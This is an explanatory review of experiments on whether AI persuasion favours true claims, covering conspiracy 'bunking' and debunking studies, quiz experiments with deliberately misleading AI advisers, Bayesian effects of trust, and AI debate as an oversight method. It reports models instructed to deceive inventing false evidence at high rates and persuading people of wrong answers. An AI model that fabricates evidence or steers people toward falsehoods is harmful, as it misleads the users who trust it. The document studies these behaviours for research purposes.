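1. More and better evidence supports true conclusions than false ones.
2. A capable AI can find that evidence and present it.
3. People can tell strong arguments from weak ones.
4. So an AI arguing for the truth will persuade people more than one arguing for a falsehood.

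Costello and colleagues set out much of this reasoning before testing it in 2026, and most of its support comes from two older works. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are fairly good at deciding whom to trust and that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this follows from how communication evolves. If listening had harmed people more than it helped, they would have evolved to stop listening. Humans rely on each other's word far more than other great apes do, so they must have some way of filtering out bad information. Mercier calls it open vigilance, meaning that people can accept a lot of what they hear because they check it. In laboratory studies, he says, people with a strong but mistaken intuition about a logic problem change their minds quite easily when given a good argument for the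 right answer.

*Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a 2017 Slate Star Codex essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it favours the side that is right, which can present stronger evidence and cite more experts. Violence and moving documentaries can work equally well for either side. Alexander limits this claim to ideal conditions, which he thinks may never occur. Both people must want the discussion, respect each other and stick to the subject, and it helps to have a phone within reach to look up simple facts. A polite chatbot meets several of these conditions, but experiments often rule out the phone. Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up and excluded those who admitted doing so.

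### Whether the AI has better evidence for the truth

Experiments on conspiracy theories support the claim that true conclusions have more evidence behind them. GPT-4o was much less persuasive when it had to promote the theories accurately, and it sometimes ended up arguing against them. In Study 4 of their 2026 paper, Costello and colleagues allowed four newer models to invent evidence. When promoting a theory, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 40.7% of the time, xAI's Grok 4 82.1% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 88.6%. These rates are consistent with real evidence being scarce, but the permission to invent may also explain them. Jones and colleagues similarly noticed that GPT-4.5 had trouble coherently defending some of the wrong answers in their quiz experiments.

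The claim that the truth has more evidence is weaker for policies and candidates, because both sides have real facts to cite. Even where the truth does have more evidence, the format may prevent an AI from using it. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, the honest and deceptive explanations did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. That made the comparison cleaner, but the honest AI could not offer more evidence than the deceptive one. Having more real evidence also helps less against an opponent who can invent evidence.

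Capable AI models can usually find the evidence for a true conclusion if the subject is well documented. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked five commercial models to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technical developments. The models were right 85% to 93% of the time before hearing any arguments. Models are less dependable on very recent events. Gemini, for example, told some participants that Charlie Kirk was still alive. A model that knows a subject well can also write more plausible falsehoods about it, so greater capability helps both truthful and deceptive persuasion.

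### Whether people can tell strong arguments from weak ones

People can recognise a strong argument if they can check it. Someone who hears the solution to a logic problem can follow each step, but participants could rarely check an AI's factual claims during a conversation, so they had to judge them by how plausible they sounded. Bonnefon and Bago concluded from the 2024 study that sufficiently compelling evidence can counter even entrenched beliefs, but false evidence can also be compelling.

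Jones and colleagues' results differ according to how much participants already knew. The first conversation in their quiz experiments was about a question the participant had answered with high confidence. Across the first two experiments, when the AI disagreed with the participant, it persuaded 84% of people if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. There was no such gap on the questions people were least sure about. In the first experiment, the AI succeeded on those questions 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, which was not a statistically significant difference. Participants' accuracy on them was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

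Jones and colleagues suggest that unsure people know too little about a question to notice false statements. That is plausible, but they planned the comparison of first conversations after registering their hypotheses. People who are confidently wrong may also be easier to persuade than people who are confidently right, because their reasons are worse.

Participants were also poor at working out why an AI was wrong. In the first experiment, they learned the correct answer after each conversation, so those with a consistently wrong adviser could see that it was unreliable. But they gave almost the same rating to the explanation that it had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to the explanation that it had been instructed to mislead them (5.9). People find it hard to watch for bad motives when a dishonest adviser sounds like a confused one.

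Participants' ratings of the arguments do not show that they recognised the better ones. In the first two 2026 conspiracy experiments, they rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as having the stronger arguments. Costello and colleagues also pooled all four experiments, keeping only conversations in which the AI had followed its instructions. In that analysis, a combined rating of strength, informativeness, collaboration and impartiality favoured the debunking AI by 0.23 standard deviations. The paper's main text does not explain the reversal. The debunking AI's advantage was about the same whether conversations contained many falsehoods or few, so participants do not seem to have been reacting to the falsehoods.

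Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's book accepts that people are much less gullible than many suppose, but questions whether this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. The AI experiments fit that view, and they also complicate Mercier's theory. He told 80,000 Hours that people sensibly ignore much of what they read because they cannot exchange arguments with the writer, but that in conversations with friends and colleagues they mostly change their minds when they should. People can argue back with a chatbot, so on his account they could be more open to it than to a leaflet, whether or not it is honest.

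### How trust can make the effects symmetrical

Reasonable people can be equally easy to persuade in both directions. This is consistent with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence. Under the rule, the odds that a claim is true are multiplied by how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose a listener thinks a theory has a 50% chance of being true and assumes that the AI takes the true side nine times in ten. If the AI argues for the theory, her belief rises to 90%. On her assumption, the AI is nine times as likely to argue for the theory if it is true (90%) as if it is false (10%), so her odds go from even to 9 to 1. If the AI argues against the theory, her belief falls to 10%. In both cases she moves 40 points towards the AI's side without considering its arguments.

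Suppose the experimenters had flipped a coin to decide which side the AI would take. The AI would then have been equally likely to argue for the theory whether it was true or false, so the side it took would have given her no evidence about the theory. The multiplier would be 1, and she should have stayed at 50%. Her calculation was correct, but she was wrong about how the AI's side was chosen.

Most participants presumably bring their everyday trust in AI into an experiment, and the experimenters randomly assign which side the AI argues. We should therefore expect this trust to shift beliefs a good deal, and equally in both directions. The arguments themselves would shift beliefs further, but this extra shift would also be equal if invented evidence looks as good as real evidence.

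The same trust in the AI shifts belief equally in both directions only if the person starts at 50%. Someone who starts at 25% would rise by 50 points if the AI argued for the theory and fall by only about 21 if it argued against it. Trust in the verdict may therefore partly explain why deception did better with false headlines in Danry and colleagues' experiment, where ratings started at about the equivalent of 25%, although a rating from 1 to 5 is not exactly a probability.

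Several findings fit this account. Costello and colleagues used a causal forest to look for the people whom the AI could persuade most. The gap between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it was 5.4 points wider for each extra standard deviation of trust in AI, and 4.2 points narrower for each extra standard deviation of AI use. Frequent users may have learned to discount what AI tells them, but they may also differ from other people in other ways.

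Jones and colleagues found that trust started high and fell only when people received evidence against the AI. A consistently wrong AI persuaded people about as well as a consistently right one unless they learned the correct answers. Even after participants in the first experiment had seen the wrong AI make four errors in a row, it persuaded 61% of them on the final question, compared with the roughly 40% the researchers would expect by chance.

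Trust in the AI's verdict does not explain everything. In the third experiment, the AI always argued for the wrong answer to the final question, which participants had already answered correctly and with great confidence. A conversation changed 42% of people's answers, compared with 17% for a one-line hint naming the answer the AI supported. The arguments therefore added a good deal, even in support of a false answer.

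To test directly whether people's everyday trust in AI produces much of the effect, researchers could tell some participants in advance that a coin flip had decided the AI's side. If trust does matter this much, the AI should move those participants less in both directions. No experiment seems to have done this. General warnings are a weaker test, because people can still assume that the AI is usually right. The consent form in the 2026 conspiracy experiments disclosed that the information might not be accurate, and the AI still changed people's beliefs substantially.

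### What differs between the studies

The table compares Danry and colleagues' main experiment, Costello and colleagues' 2026 conspiracy experiments and Jones and colleagues' quiz experiments. A difference counts as tested if the researchers varied or measured it within their own work. It counts as conjecture if the only evidence comes from comparing studies that also differ in other ways.

| What differs | Likely effect on the comparison | Tested or conjecture |
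|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | Deception looks stronger when people start near the truth, as they did with headlines. Starting near the middle gives roughly equal effects. | Partly tested. The quiz experiments balanced right and wrong starting answers. No one has repeated the headline experiment that way. |
| Confidence in the starting belief | The truth had an advantage only when people were already sure of their answer. | Tested in the quiz experiments, in an unplanned analysis. |
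| One-line explanation or dialogue | A dialogue gives an AI more room to use the evidence for a true conclusion. | Partly tested. In the quiz experiments, the truth had no advantage when the AI gave only a bare hint. The comparison between a short explanation and a dialogue is conjecture. |
| An AI that explains or one that tries to persuade | An AI that is trying to persuade may choose better evidence for either side. | Conjecture. Telling an honest AI to inform rather than persuade made little difference. |
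| Freedom to invent evidence | An accuracy rule weakens the case for false theories. | Tested with GPT-4o, but on separately recruited groups. |
| Average or large shifts | Average shifts were about equal, but debunking produced more very large ones. | Tested in the conspiracy experiments, in an unplanned analysis. |
| Private belief or public statement | Debunking changed what people would post much more than bunking did. | Tested in a planned analysis, with imaginary posts. |
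| Model strength | Newer models moved people further in both directions. | Four newer models tested side by side. The comparison with older models is conjecture. |

The result for large shifts comes mainly from the first conspiracy experiment, where debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more and bunking moved 7%. Bunking produced more small changes. Costello and colleagues interpret this to mean that bunking convinced many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking convinced fewer people to give one up more completely. They saw the pattern again in Study 4. Starting beliefs may explain part of the gap. Participants began between 25 and 75 and averaged 55, so slightly more of them had room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40.

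The result for public statements is the clearest sign of a truth advantage in an experiment where the AI could invent evidence. In Study 4, people wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. Bunking by Claude or Grok raised the share who would publish a supporting post by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. Gemini's effect was even smaller.

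Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing false content can damage their reputation. This fits the finding that debunking also changed the posts of people whose private belief had not moved towards the AI's side. People may need to be quite certain of a theory before they promote it, so a little doubt may be enough to keep them quiet. If so, the truth has an advantage here because most conspiracy theories are embarrassing to be wrong about, and people might be less cautious about sharing a respectable falsehood. The experiment also measured only intentions, because the researchers did not want anyone to publish conspiracy theories.

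The size of debunking's advantage depends on which conversations are counted. When the AI followed its instructions, debunking shifted willingness to write and share posts about three times as much as bunking did. Across all participants, the shift was 28 times as large, mainly because GPT-5.2 often refused to promote theories.

GPT-5.2 was also the exception in the belief ratings from Study 4. These are simple before-and-after changes in points:

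| Model | Rise in belief when told to bunk | Fall in belief when told to debunk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 (belief fell) | Much larger than its bunking effect |

The first three models did not consistently favour either direction, and most of their effects were larger than the 12 to 13 points standard GPT-4o achieved. But they wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, roughly twice as many as GPT-4o, so their larger effects may come from length as well as ability. When told to argue for the theory, GPT-5.2 did so in only 21.4% of conversations and argued against it in 62.5%. A strong model does not necessarily favour the truth, but its developer can train it to be much harder to use for deception.

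### Whether an opposing voice restores the advantage

In all of these experiments, each participant heard from only one AI. The Bayesian example suggests that adding a second AI to argue the other side could change the outcome. If the listener trusts both equally, the first AI's choice of side multiplies her odds by nine and the second AI's choice divides them by nine, which leaves her at 50%. Only the arguments can then move her, so any advantage that true arguments have could show up in the result.

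Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debates between AIs in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The proposal depends on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to refute.

According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, experiments with debates have had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues (2024) kept the hidden text and used AI debaters. Judges were more accurate when stronger models debated, and optimising the debaters for persuasiveness improved accuracy further. In that setting, persuasive skill helped the true answer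 more than the false one. But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed the hidden text, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

The debates with a hidden text probably worked because the debaters could tell the judge things she did not know. That makes them a good model for a person asking an AI about an unfamiliar subject, but a worse one for someone who already has a firm, mistaken opinion.

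Carro and colleagues tested people's existing beliefs more directly. They chose ten little-known subjects and recruited people so that about half started with a correct general belief about their subject and half with a mistaken one. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Among people who instead heard a single AI argue for one of the two statements, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. That is similar to the result for the unsure questions in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, where a single adviser also left people no more accurate than before.

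The gain from debate is uncertain. The published percentages imply that only 92 people read these debates, so the true value behind the final 57.6% could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The group also started unusually low, so some of the rise may have come from people who guessed badly the first time and guessed again. The final difference of about 9 points between debate and the single adviser could also be due to chance.

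Other results in the same study make the gain more believable. When Carro and colleagues included people who had read a debate before discussing it in a group, 61.3% chose correctly after the debate. Among those who were at least 75% confident, 74% did. These figures suggest that debate gives the truth a real but modest advantage, and that people who are more confident after a debate are somewhat more likely to be right. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them, so a few of the "correct" answers may be disputable.

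Rahman and colleagues had already found in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) that both human and AI judges assessed factual claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. One AI judge, GPT-4o, was 69.8% accurate after debates, comparable to the human judges.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably in Carro and colleagues' study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant. The researchers also had panels of AI judges discuss a debate they had read, with some instructed to start from a false belief. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges who were outnumbered but right gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while judges who were outnumbered and wrong adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models the pattern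 reversed, with 11.1% giving up the correct answer and 27.8% adopting it. Adding another participant therefore seems to help only if it brings something different to the discussion, and copies of the same AI may just reinforce a shared mistake.

Costello and colleagues suggest that debunking could have the advantage online if bots on both sides compete, since it affects what people post more than bunking does. No experiment seems to have tested this by having an honest AI and a fabricating one argue about a person's own conspiracy theory at the same time. The corrective conversations after bunking come closest, but in those the honest AI argued only after the fabricating one had finished.
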